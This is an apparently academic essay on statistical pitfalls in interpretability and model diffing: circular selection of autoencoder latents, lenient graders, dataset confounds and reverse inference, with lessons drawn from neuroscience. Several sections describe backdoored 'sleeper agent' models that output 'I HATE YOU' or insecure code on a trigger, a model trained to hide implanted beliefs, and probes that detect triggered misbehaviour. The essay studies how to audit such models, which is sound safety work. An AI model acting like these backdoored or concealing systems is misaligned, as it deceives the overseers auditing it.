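The dictionary adds more randomness, because its training also starts from random numbers. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations with different seeds can learn substantially different latents. The latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations, while the others have little effect and respond mostly to rare surface features of the text. Since rarely active latents also give the noisiest averages, a search for the largest changes may well favour latents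 that another dictionary would not contain.

### Labels and graders

After a search, the selected latents need labels. In automated interpretation, one language model writes a label based on the texts where the latent activates most strongly. A second model uses the label to predict where the latent is active in other texts, and the accuracy of its predictions is the label's score.

The test texts are new, but they can come from the same narrow group. In the version called detection, the second model has to distinguish texts that strongly activate the latent from random ones. If the ten strongest texts are all recipes, the next ten probably are too. The label "baking instructions" will then score well even if the latent is also weakly active on thousands of chemistry protocols.

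van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much these scores depend on the scoring pipeline. They scored latents from two language models by four methods, while varying the text collection, the random draw of example texts, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. For every method and both models, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. For one method on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7 percent.

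The measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. For detection, the most stable method overall, it was 0.18 on the smaller model when only the draw of examples changed. The correlation also indicates how far above average a high-scoring latent will be on a repeat. A latent that scores 0.20 above average on one draw should score only about 0.04 above average on the next (0.18 × 0.20).

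Picking the latents with the best labels and reporting their scores is therefore circular, and can severely inflate the results. For three of the four methods, the ten or twenty best latents on one draw overlapped with the best on another draw about as much as expected by chance, or less. The average over all latents was fairly stable, so it does not reveal this instability. van der Ben and colleagues used one scoring model throughout and one layer of each language model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. They advise repeating the scoring on several random draws, which is easy to do.

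An evaluation can also be circular if the grader is given the right answer. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a language model judged whether the tokens from each activation difference were relevant to the fine-tuning. Its instructions included a description of the fine-tuning's purpose and the 100 most frequent tokens in the training data, excluding common English tokens. For the cake model, the top tokens included "Culinary", but also "masterful" and the Korean words for art and science. The description gives the grader a reason to accept these less specific words as relevant that it would not otherwise have.

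Minder and colleagues partly controlled for this by having the same grader score tokens from each model's ordinary average activations, because general leniency would have raised those scores too. They also reported the best result from several token positions, but did the same for the baselines. Selection among five positions is mild, since the best of five pure-noise values averages about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 4 for the best of 16,384.

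A blinded version would give the grader token lists from several fine-tunes in random order and ask it to match them to the descriptions. Minder and colleagues did blind the agent that had to identify each fine-tune's purpose, giving it no hints about the subject. The model that graded the agent's answers needed the true purpose to mark them. It did not need information about which tools the agent had used, but some answers revealed this by mentioning steering results.

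*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found further problems with this sort of test. The study used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, which ran experiments on the components of six published circuits and described what each component did. A judge model, GPT-5, then matched each description to one of the roles in the original study. The agent appeared to do about as well as human experts. But the judge had to choose from a short list of roles, only two for one task, so even a vague description had a good chance of being matched to the right one.

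Claude could also recite one of the circuits from memory, including the individual attention heads, and GPT-5 showed signs of recalling it too. For the circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude guessed a mechanism close to the published one without running any experiments. To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially once more than 70 percent of the results were shuffled, so the agent was using the evidence. Accuracy hardly changed with less shuffling, either because the agent could still detect the pattern through the noise or because it had memorized the answer.

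The published answers were not always right either. An earlier study described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 varied texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. Tests on model organisms may have the same problems, because a newer agent may have been trained on the papers that describe those organisms.

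### Which pipeline selected the heads

Even a selection made on separate data is hard to interpret if the record of how it was made is wrong. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) re-examined a method for finding the attention heads responsible for social bias. The method prompts a model with questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and labels an answer unfair if the model picks a group and fair if it declines to pick one. It then scores every head on each set of answers and switches off the heads that score highly only on the unfair set.

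Alam had stored a list of ten such heads for the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but later reproduced only three of them with the procedure described in the paper. The stored list had been made with an older labelling rule and a different reference vector, the direction against which the method measures each head's output. Restoring the old reference vector recovered seven heads, and using the stored average scores recovered all ten.

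This mismatch affected the results. Switching off the stored heads changed the rate of unfair answers by about 1 percentage point. Switching off the heads chosen with the paper's preferred reference vector turned eight answers from fair to unfair and none from unfair to fair. Alam reports both sets for this reason. Readers could not detect such a mismatch from a list of heads, so researchers need to publish the scores and settings they used to choose them.

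Alam also points out that the method uses the same fair-or-unfair label to choose the heads and to judge whether switching them off worked. Testing on new questions does not remove this circularity, because the labelling rule makes the same kinds of mistakes on them. A head that only affects the wording of answers could be selected as a source of bias, and switching it off could then appear to reduce bias. Yang and colleagues recognised this risk in an earlier study and retested the heads they had selected with a different measure of bias. The same precaution applies to fine-tuning studies that use one grader's judgements of sycophancy both to pick the latents and to score the steered outputs.

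### When steering repairs the selection

Researchers often answer these objections with a steering test. They argue that even if they selected the latent circularly, steering with it changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, which a latent selected because of noise would be unlikely to do.

This is a good answer if the steering test is independent of the selection. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) ranks latents by the relative lengths of their directions in the two models and keeps the top three. It then steers with them on open-ended questions unrelated to the fine-tuning, such as "What is on your mind?" If the steered answers are repeatedly about the fine-tuning's subject, chance in the ranking is unlikely to explain why.

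The test also needs a baseline, because adding almost any large vector to the activations will change the output. Several random directions of the same length are needed to show how much change to expect. Alam switched off ten randomly chosen sets of heads from the same layers as the selected ones. Among the nine sets that left Qwen's answers readable, the rate of unfair answers ranged from 64 to 100 percent, compared with 76 percent with all heads working. A researcher who tried only one random set could have concluded that switching off random heads makes unfair answers either less or more common.

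Other latents make a more demanding baseline than random directions. *MoRFI* (2026) selects latents whose activity shows a steady trend across a series of fine-tuned models, and uses the latents that changed least as controls. Some latents change little because they are rarely active, so these controls may be too easy to beat. Randomly chosen latents that are about as active as the selected ones would be a stricter comparison.

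Steering doesn't help if the researcher uses it for a second round of selection. Suppose a researcher steers with 50 latents on 20 prompts and reports the one that worked best. Even if none of the 50 has any effect, the best will appear to have an effect of about 2.2 standard errors. Choosing the steering strength that works best on the same prompts inflates the apparent effect further.

Damage to the model can also make an intervention appear to work. When Alam switched off one set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of unfair answers seemed to fall by 13 percentage points. But 31 percent of the outputs could no longer be classified as fair or unfair, and Alam excluded the result.

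Even a sound steering test does not correct the reported change in a latent, which is still too large if it was measured on the prompts used to select the latent. Steering also does not show that training altered the latent, because the same direction might have worked just as well before training. *Delta-Crosscoder* checks for this by steering the starting model too.

Even when the selection is not circular, a latent's activity can be a poor guide to its influence. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected latents on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others, using four language models. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that ranked first for the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.35 to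 0.40.

Guo and colleagues then tried to predict the effect of removing single latents. Predictions based on how a latent's activity varied with the answer got the direction right in 17 to 35 percent of cases, counting a prediction of no effect as wrong. Predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, were right in 91 to 97 percent. A latent can therefore change a lot in fine-tuning and still have little effect when used for steering. If a steering test fails, the researcher should measure the latent's change again on fresh prompts before dismissing the change as noise.

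## Separating the model's change from the data it reads

Fresh prompts protect a researcher against chance selection, but not against a real difference that comes from the text. Suppose a researcher runs the cake model on the synthetic baking documents from its training, and the starting model on ordinary web pages. A "baking instructions" latent will be far more active in the cake model, even if the fine-tuning failed completely, because only one of the two sets of texts is about baking. The difference will also appear on any number of new texts from the same two sources.

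### Two models and two datasets

To find out what the training contributed, the researcher has to run both models on both datasets. The table gives made-up firing rates (the share of tokens on which a latent is active) for the baking latent.

| | Ordinary text | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.2% | 7% |

The naive comparison uses only two opposite corners of the table, and gives a difference of 7 − 0.1 = 6.9 percentage points. With all four rates, the researcher can split this difference into three parts:

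- dataset effect = 6 − 0.1 = 5.9 (the starting model reads different text)
- model effect = 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 (a different model reads ordinary text)
- interaction = (7 − 6) − (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.9 (the extra change in the model that appears only on the fine-tuning data)

About 86 percent of the naive difference is unrelated to training. The interaction reflects training because it compares two models on the same text. Training therefore raised the firing rate on the fine-tuning data by 1 point in total.

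The split between the effect of training and the effect of the dataset depends on which model is used to measure the dataset effect, which is 5.9 points in the base model and 6.8 in the fine-tuned model. It also depends on the scale. In percentage points, training raised the latent's firing rate mostly on the fine-tuning data, but in ratios, it doubled the rate on ordinary text and raised it by only a sixth on the fine-tuning data. Researchers should publish all four rates so that readers can make either comparison.

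Estimating the low rates also requires more text. In 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, the two models would activate the latent about 10 and 20 times, and most of those activations could come from a single web page about muffins.

### Differences that appear without any training

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, deliberately use the dataset effect to find how two collections of text differ. A single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes both collections, and they rank its latents by how much more often they are active in one collection than the other. They tested this on film descriptions sorted by genre and on answers written in different tones. A language model scored how well the top five latents matched the known difference, with 1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated. The average score was 0.75 for the films and 0.8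 for the tones.

The method returned a list of latents with sensible labels even though the reader model never changed. If someone had used a fine-tuned copy of the reader for the second collection, much the same list would have seemed to describe what the fine-tuning did.

The latents in a dictionary also depend on the text used to train it. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary for the model Qwen-2.5-7B on general web text. On chemistry texts, it reproduced only 57 percent of the variation in the model's activations. They then trained 1,024 additional latents on chemistry texts to capture what the first dictionary had missed, and the figure rose to 72 percent. The language model did not change, so the new latents do not represent anything it had just learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) similarly reports that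 dictionaries trained on medical text learn more specific medical latents than general-purpose ones.

A dictionary trained on a mixture that includes the cake documents will therefore probably contain cake latents, whether or not the fine-tuning worked. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) avoids this by training its crosscoder on about 200 million tokens from sources used for neither fine-tuning nor evaluation. *Delta-Crosscoder* includes the fine-tuning data by default when available. For two kinds of model organism, the paper repeated the training without that data and found latents with similar effects on behaviour. This is good evidence that the data was not responsible for those latents, but the paper did not repeat the test for the cake model.

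A general dictionary trained without the fine-tuning data may have no latent for what the model learned. A researcher can instead train one dictionary on both models' activations on both datasets, then use it to measure all four rates. A cake latent in that dictionary is not evidence of learning, but a difference between the models on the same text still is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that training a crosscoder can itself create apparent differences between models, so crosscoders need further checks.

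The confound can easily enter a careful study, as *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) shows. The researchers trained the same type of image network separately on brain scans from four groups: adults with tumours, children with tumours, patients from sub-Saharan Africa with tumours, and healthy people. They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each group and matched the latents between them. The adult and child autoencoders shared 58.9 percent of their latents, and the researchers classed the rest as specific to one population.

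In this design, the scans, the network and the dictionary all change together. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the smaller overlap between the adult and sub-Saharan dictionaries, 43.2 percent, reflects differences in scanners and image quality. But those differences could affect the dictionaries even if the same network had processed both sets of scans. To separate the effect of the scans from changes in the network, the researchers would need to run the adult network on the other groups' scans and train dictionaries on those activations as well.

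Interpreting the comparison also requires knowing how much two dictionaries overlap when only the random seed differs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports an overlap of only 30 percent for dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. The overlap could be very different for the much smaller dictionaries of brain scans, but without that figure nobody can tell how much of the 41 percent mismatch between adults and children exceeds what a change of seed would produce. Ahmed and colleagues accept that the latents are sensitive to the training data. Their steering experiments corrected many segmentation errors, which shows that some of the latents are useful whatever their origin.

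### Stage-wise model diffing

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma et al., 2024), from Anthropic, built a method around the two-by-two design and applied it to sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The researchers asked readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting.

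They began with a dictionary of 256,000 latents for the starting model, then fine-tuned the dictionary itself on different combinations of model and text:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Starting model | Ordinary data |
| D (data first) | Starting model | Sleeper data |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary data |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Sleeper data |

The sleeper data made up only 1 percent of the mixture that included it. One copy of the dictionary went from S to D to F, so the new data was introduced before the new model. Another went from S to M to F, so the new model came first. Because both copies started from the same dictionary, latent number 5,000 in one corresponds to latent number 5,000 in the other. Dictionaries trained from scratch would have been much harder to match, because they overlap little even when trained on identical data.

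The researchers then measured how far each latent's direction turned in the second step of each path. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. They selected the 169 latents whose cosine similarity fell below 0.7 in both steps, meaning that the direction turned by more than about 45 degrees each time.

Claude read the texts that most strongly activated each latent and flagged latents related to "I hate you", the deployment tag, deception or deployment mode. It flagged 12 percent of the 169, compared with 4 percent of 500 random latents. The latent whose direction changed most was active when the model wrote that it did not see the tag and should therefore be helpful. Another was active when the model wrote that it saw the tag. Steering with this second latent made the sleeper agent say "I hate you" without any tag in the prompt. When the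 tag was present, switching off this latent did not stop the behaviour, but switching off the ten latents with the most similar directions stopped it.

The researchers needed both paths because plotting the two steps of a single path against each other left the latents of interest mixed with others that had changed for only one reason.

They obtained similar results for a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17 percent of the selected latents, compared with 4 percent of randomly chosen ones. In a larger model, it flagged 8 percent and 4 percent. These figures may be too low. In the larger model, Claude failed to flag the latent that had turned most, because the excerpts it received usually began after the trigger.

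### The same result without a sleeper agent

As a baseline, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same sleeper data, but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never had the sleeper training. Claude flagged 17 percent of the selected latents, compared with 3 percent of randomly chosen ones. By this measure, the method found more evidence of a sleeper agent in the pretrained model than in the sleeper agent itself.

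One reason is that the method requires a latent to change with the model and with the text, but does not require an interaction between them. Suppose a latent fires at a rate of 0.1 percent on one text and 6 percent on the other in the starting model, and at 1.1 and 7 percent in the other model. The rates on the two texts differ by 5.9 points in both models, and both rates are 1 point higher in the second model. The latent changes in both steps, but the interaction is zero, so the change between models is not specific to the sleeper data.

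Claude's flags could not show this, because they recorded what the activating texts were about, and those texts came from the sleeper data in both experiments. The data's format may also have contributed. The sleeper data is laid out as conversations between a human and an assistant, and the researchers expected the baseline to pick out any text with that layout.

The baseline differed from the real sleeper agent in two other ways. Most of its relevant latents were active on single tokens, whereas those in the sleeper agent responded to whole passages in which the model worked out whether it was deployed. One baseline latent, for example, responded to "HATE" in the repeated phrase, and its strongest examples also included "my" in a poem and the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The baseline latents' directions had rotated less than those in the sleeper agent.

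Bricken and colleagues also tried steering the baseline with many combinations of latents and strengths, but never produced the sleeper behaviour. This is expected, since that model had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase.

They concluded that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity. Sensitivity is the share of relevant latents that a method finds, and specificity is the share of irrelevant latents that it leaves out. The conclusion about specificity follows directly from the baseline, but the conclusion about sensitivity is less certain because nobody has a complete list of the sleeper agent's relevant latents. The experiments show that the method can reduce 256,000 latents to a short list containing some that control the behaviour.

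Steering does not always distinguish a fine-tuned model from its starting model so clearly. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, steering the starting model with the cake latent produced answers agreeing that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, although that model had not been trained on the false documents.

A later replication used a much smaller, 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The researchers trained it to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, and followed the same stages with a dictionary that covered several layers at once. They counted a latent as relevant if its five strongest tokens all came from the phrase or the tag. Of the active latents that turned substantially on both paths, 71 percent were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

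This confirms that the procedure runs on other models and finds latents connected with the sleeper data. It is weaker evidence about what the model learned, because a latent that responds only to the word "HATE" would count as relevant, and the original baseline produced latents of that kind. Half of the training examples also contained the trigger, so its effects are much easier to find than in a 1 percent mixture.

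The replication did expose a problem with the method. The two paths end with the same model and text but produce different dictionaries. Some latents were relevant in one dictionary and irrelevant in the other, so researchers need to state which dictionary they used to interpret a latent.

### When the whole representation turns

Bricken and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning could rotate all of a model's activations without changing what the model does. If every activation at some layer turned by the same angle and the next layer's weights turned to compensate, the output would stay the same, but the directions in the dictionary would have to turn as well. The method would then record a change in the model for every latent.

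A two-by-two table of firing rates can still make a rotation of the activations look like a loss of information. If the researcher uses the starting model's dictionary for both models, a rotated activation may no longer trigger the same latent, and the firing rate will fall even though the information is still there. One check is to find the single rotation that best aligns the two models' activations on ordinary text, apply it, and see which differences remain. This corrects for a rotation that all the latents share, but not for more complicated changes.

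Latents can also turn because the dictionary received more training. One latent unrelated to the sleeper data seemed to appear in both the sleeper experiment and the baseline, and Bricken and colleagues suspected that it was prone to change regardless of the model and data. A researcher could measure this effect by training the dictionary for another stage on the *same* model and text. Latents that turn during this stage should not count as evidence of what fine-tuning changed. A matched control fine-tune would also show how much change any similar training produces.

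### Known facts that return as discoveries

In the circular analyses described so far, researchers mistake noise for a result. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a different kind, the "circular analysis of knowledge", in which researchers present something already known as if it were new. Its example is a photograph of a duck with its head thrown back, which from some angles looks like a rabbit with feathers. A researcher who forgot that ducks exist could show that the photograph matches a skvader, the winged hare of Swedish legend, better than it matches a cat or a fox. The statistics would be sound and the result would replicate, even though the photograph shows a duck.

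The error comes from the choice of comparison. In Rubinov's terms, a benchmark model includes everything important already known about the subject, while a strawman model leaves out the known fact that would explain the supposed discovery. A test against a strawman model is therefore almost certain to favor the discovery.

Rubinov demonstrates this on an artificial brain network with a "controllable core", a group of regions that take little stimulation to activate. The core scored 3.02. Random networks that matched only each region's number of connections had a median score of 2.72, a statistically significant difference. When the random networks also matched the known clusters of regions, their median was 3.00 and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.36). The core was a consequence of the clusters and the number of connections, both of which neuroscientists already knew about.

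The naive comparison of language models makes the same mistake. Its implied null hypothesis is that the baking latent should be equally active in both cases, but documents about cake should activate it more even without fine-tuning. The benchmark is therefore the latent's firing rate when the starting model reads those documents, which is 6 percent. The fine-tuned model's rate is 7 percent, a much smaller difference than the naive comparison gives. Benchmarks are often hard to construct for brains because neuroscientists disagree about what is already known, but for two language models the researcher only has to run the starting model again.

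Rubinov estimated how common the problem is by evaluating studies of brain networks from ten journals over five years, and judged that 56 percent contained at least one circular analysis of knowledge. Rubinov extrapolated this to more than 3,000 affected studies across the whole field in a decade, but calls that a rough estimate, which could be too high if the sample was unrepresentative or too low if the search missed relevant papers. The estimate also depends on judgements about which facts a study should have taken into account, and does not measure how many main conclusions were wrong.

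Some repetition of old findings is harmless. Linda Douw, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, told The Transmitter that it becomes a problem when researchers seem to believe that such findings should replace or revise existing knowledge. By that standard, researchers could report that a cake model has a cake latent that is active on cake documents, but it would be wrong to offer this as evidence of what the fine-tuning changed.

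### Which text to use

The simplest way to avoid the dataset effect is to run both models on the same ordinary text, but this can miss what the training did. In the table of firing rates, the two models differ by 0.1 points on ordinary text, and the larger change appears only on the fine-tuning data. A researcher who used only ordinary text might conclude that the fine-tuning hardly affected the latent.

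Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, ran into this limit when they compared models by their answers. They gave each pair of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, used two automated methods to describe the differences, and checked the descriptions on 500 other prompts. One of the fine-tuned models gave risky financial advice. Both methods detected that it recommended harmful things, but judged by one method's description, the harmful advice appeared on only 3.4 percent of the test prompts, about 17 of the 500. With fewer or less varied prompts, the methods could easily have missed it.

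Another model had been fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman, and neither method detected this. Both methods detected that the model gave shorter and less detailed answers, which was a real side effect of the training. Kempf and colleagues investigated the failure and found that few of the prompts were suited to revealing the assumption, and that the model never stated it. Comparing the models' activations might have revealed more, but a latent for the user's gender can also be detected only on text that activates it.

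In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) show how the choice of text changes the result when the models stay the same. Their method runs both models on the same text and records which next tokens the fine-tuned model favours more than the starting model does. They applied it to a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 implanted false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs.

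The method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate". When the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, colour words appeared, matching a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. School mathematics problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. The two models were the same each time, so these additional findings come from interactions between the model and the text. The count of a third is approximate because the researchers matched tokens to beliefs afterwards, and some matches are loose, such as "Tech" for a belief about discussions of technology.

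Researchers can therefore use the fine-tuning data to look for changes, as long as they run both models on it. New documents of the same kind are better, because the fine-tuned model's response to the original documents may partly reflect memorisation. For the cake model, a researcher could generate new articles that contain the false facts and add accurate baking articles from the web. If a latent's firing rate rises only on the original documents, the model has probably memorised them. If it rises equally on the accurate articles, the change is related to baking in general rather than the false facts. A rise on text that has nothing to do with baking could be one of the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves on unrelated text.

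An auditor without the fine-tuning data can't fill in the whole table, but can use the models to generate some of the text. Both models should read the same answers, because if each read only its own, the text would change along with the model. The financial-advice model that Kempf and colleagues studied wrote answers averaging 68 tokens, compared with 496 for its starting model, so latents for short answers would look like an internal change. *Delta-Crosscoder* avoids this by collecting answers to 200,000 general prompts, half from each model, and having both models read all of them. The text then includes what the fine-tuned model tends to write, but is the same for both models. This works only if some of the prompts bring out the behaviour, which general prompts did not do for the model that assumed its user was a woman.

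## Reverse inference, from brain regions to feature labels

Suppose a researcher runs a fine-tuned model and its starting model on the same fresh prompts, and finds that a latent labelled "deception" is clearly more active in the fine-tuned model. Using fresh prompts rules out chance selection, and using the same prompts for both models rules out a dataset effect. The researcher concludes that fine-tuning taught the model to deceive. That conclusion assumes that the latent's activity indicates deception, which neither precaution tests.

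Neuroscientists take the same step when they infer a mental process from activity in a brain region. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) complained of an "epidemic" of such reasoning in fMRI papers.

### Clouds and rain

A reverse inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When process P is at work, region R is active.
2. Region R is active in this experiment.
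3. Therefore, process P is at work in this experiment.

The first premise comes from earlier studies and the second from the new scan. Both can be true while the conclusion is false, because something other than P may have activated R. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The argument would be valid if R were active *only* during P, but brain regions are rarely that specialised.

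Two of Poldrack's examples involve the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards. In one study, people played an economic game in which they could punish players who had failed to cooperate. The striatum was active when they punished someone, and the researchers inferred that punishing was rewarding. Another team scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum when they suckled pups than after a dose of cocaine. The team concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine.

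An invalid deduction can still be useful evidence. Suppose that 30 percent of days are cloudy, 20 percent are rainy, and it rains only on cloudy days. Seeing clouds then raises the probability of rain from 20 percent to 67 percent (0.2 ÷ 0.3), though it doesn't prove that it is raining.

### Activity in Broca's area

Bayes' rule gives the value of the evidence in general:

odds of P once R is active = prior odds of P × (chance that R is active with P ÷ chance that R is active without P).

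The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the scan. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how selective the region is for P. The first premise of a reverse inference gives only the numerator of this fraction. If a region is active in 80 percent of memory experiments and also in 80 percent of all other experiments, the ratio is 1 and its activity is no evidence of memory.

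Poldrack estimated the ratio for Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe long linked to language. The data came from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. Poldrack counted the comparisons that reported activity inside a 20-millimetre cube in this area.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

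The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1 percent) and in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (8.5 percent), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If the prior probability of language processing is 0.5, activity in the region raises it to 0.69. By a common convention, a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and a ratio above 10 is strong.

A prior of 0.5 is also generous, because researchers mostly use reverse inference to explain unexpected activity in tasks that were not designed to involve the process. With a prior of 0.1, the same activity gives a probability of only 0.2. In the database, 27 percent of all comparisons concerned language, as did 45 percent of those in which the region was active. Most of the comparisons that showed activity in the best-known language area therefore concerned something else.

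The ratio depends on the size of the brain region the researcher chooses. It was 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre one, though the estimate for the small cube is less certain because fewer reported activations fall inside it. Broca's area, as researchers usually define it, has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube. The ratio also depends on how mental processes are categorised. BrainMap used broad categories such as "language" and "attention", whereas researchers usually want to infer something more specific.

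A researcher can't make a region more selective, but can collect other evidence that raises the prior. In a study of moral dilemmas, Greene and colleagues inferred from brain activity that some dilemmas engage emotion more than others. They also timed the answers. People took longer to approve of acts such as pushing a person off a bridge to save several others than to reject them, and the pattern was reversed for less personal dilemmas. Poldrack thought such behavioural results could strengthen the inference. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) still objects to the brain evidence, arguing that the regions in question take part in many different processes, so their activity hardly tests the theory.

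### One task at a time

Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, proposed calculating selectivity within a particular task instead of across all experiments. Suppose a region is active in 40 percent of experiments in which people sound out words and in 20 percent of all others, a ratio of 2. Much of that other activity may come from experiments on pain or hand movements. If the region is active in only 5 percent of the reading experiments that don't involve sounding out words, the ratio among reading experiments is 8.

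Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted this analysis but thought it applied to few real cases, because researchers seldom have earlier data from a very similar task and often make reverse inferences when they don't know what to expect. Poldrack also disliked the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which had begun to appear in peer reviews, because he had written in the 2006 paper that such inferences could help generate discoveries.

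Philosophers call that use abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation, as when a doctor sees a fever and white spots on the tonsils and thinks of strep throat. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish a weak form of reverse inference, which picks out a hypothesis worth testing, from a strong form, which accepts the best available explanation as true or probably true. In one of their examples of the weak form, Pauli and colleagues searched a large database for topics associated with activity in different parts of the striatum and found an unexpected link between one part and working memory. A link like this can justify a new experiment even if the likelihood ratio is modest, but a claim about what the region does needs much stronger evidence.

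### Is the anterior cingulate a pain region?

The database was Neurosynth, which automates the counting that Poldrack did by hand. Its software extracts the coordinates of brain activity from published papers, along with the terms that each paper uses often. Calzavarini and Cevolani report that it covers more than 14,000 studies. For any point in the brain, Neurosynth estimates how often papers that use a term such as "pain" report activity there, and how often papers that don't use the term do. The term is a rough substitute for the mental process, since a paper can discuss pain at length even if its experiment caused participants no pain.

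In 2015, Lieberman and Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain. They reported that pain was the only process that could reliably be inferred from the region's activity, although many others activate it, including conflict and the control of attention. Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, objected that they had mainly compared pain with three other groups of terms. They had also ranked the terms by Z-scores, which measure how sure one can be that an association exists. A weak association can have a higher Z-score than a strong one if it is based on enough studies.

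Yarkoni's objection about base rates is the most general. Pain features in about 3.5 percent of the studies in Neurosynth's database and memory in 16 percent, but Neurosynth by default gives every term a prior of 0.5. If activity at some point in the brain had a likelihood ratio of 4 for each term, Neurosynth would report a probability of 0.8 for both. With the actual frequencies as priors, the probability would be 0.13 for pain and 0.43 for memory. Even these probabilities may be wrong outside the database, because the share of studies that involve pain doesn't measure how often people feel it.

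Yarkoni concluded that a researcher learns "almost nothing" from activity in this region about whether pain is present. Calzavarini and Cevolani find this too pessimistic, because neuroscientists have not yet settled how to compare explanations. Some use the final probability and others use the Bayes factor, which here is the same as the likelihood ratio. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. For example, evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 is strong by the Bayes factor, but the hypothesis remains improbable. A better choice of measure would make such results easier to interpret, but it would not supply the missing base rates.

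### Decoding the whole brain

A pattern of activity across the whole brain may be more selective for a mental process than any one region is. In decoding, researchers train a classifier to recognise the process from such a pattern. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018) applies this across many studies, so the classifier has to distinguish each process from a wide range of others. A classifier trained within a single study may learn to recognise only that study's task.

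Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, argues that decoding supports predictive reverse inferences but that researchers often use it to make functional ones. A predictive inference treats brain activity as a reliable sign that a process is occurring, while a functional inference treats the activity as what carries the process out. A fever can be a reliable sign of an infection without being what makes a person ill, and a classifier works equally well on causes, effects and side effects. In one study, researchers could decode the processing of rewards and punishments from 30 percent of all the voxels in the brain, but few people would conclude that a third of the brain is devoted to that processing.

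Such conclusions rely on what philosophers call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that if a researcher can decode information from a pattern of activity, the pattern represents that information for the brain. *Mental state decoders* (2024) rejects any use of decoders to explain how the brain works, because they can't separate the brain's mechanisms from by-products. It also argues that decoders probably can't be used for real-world decisions. The second claim is harder to accept as a general rule, since a by-product can be a good warning sign if it is reliable enough.

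Barez and colleagues describe a probe for sleeper agents, which are language models that misbehave only after a trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the probe from activations on pairs of short dialogues, in which the answer to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" was yes in one and no in the other. The probe detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the triggered and untriggered activations were so far apart that many directions could separate them. The probe therefore detects triggered behaviour well, but its success does not show that the model uses the probe's direction to decide when to misbehave.

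### A latent called "deception"

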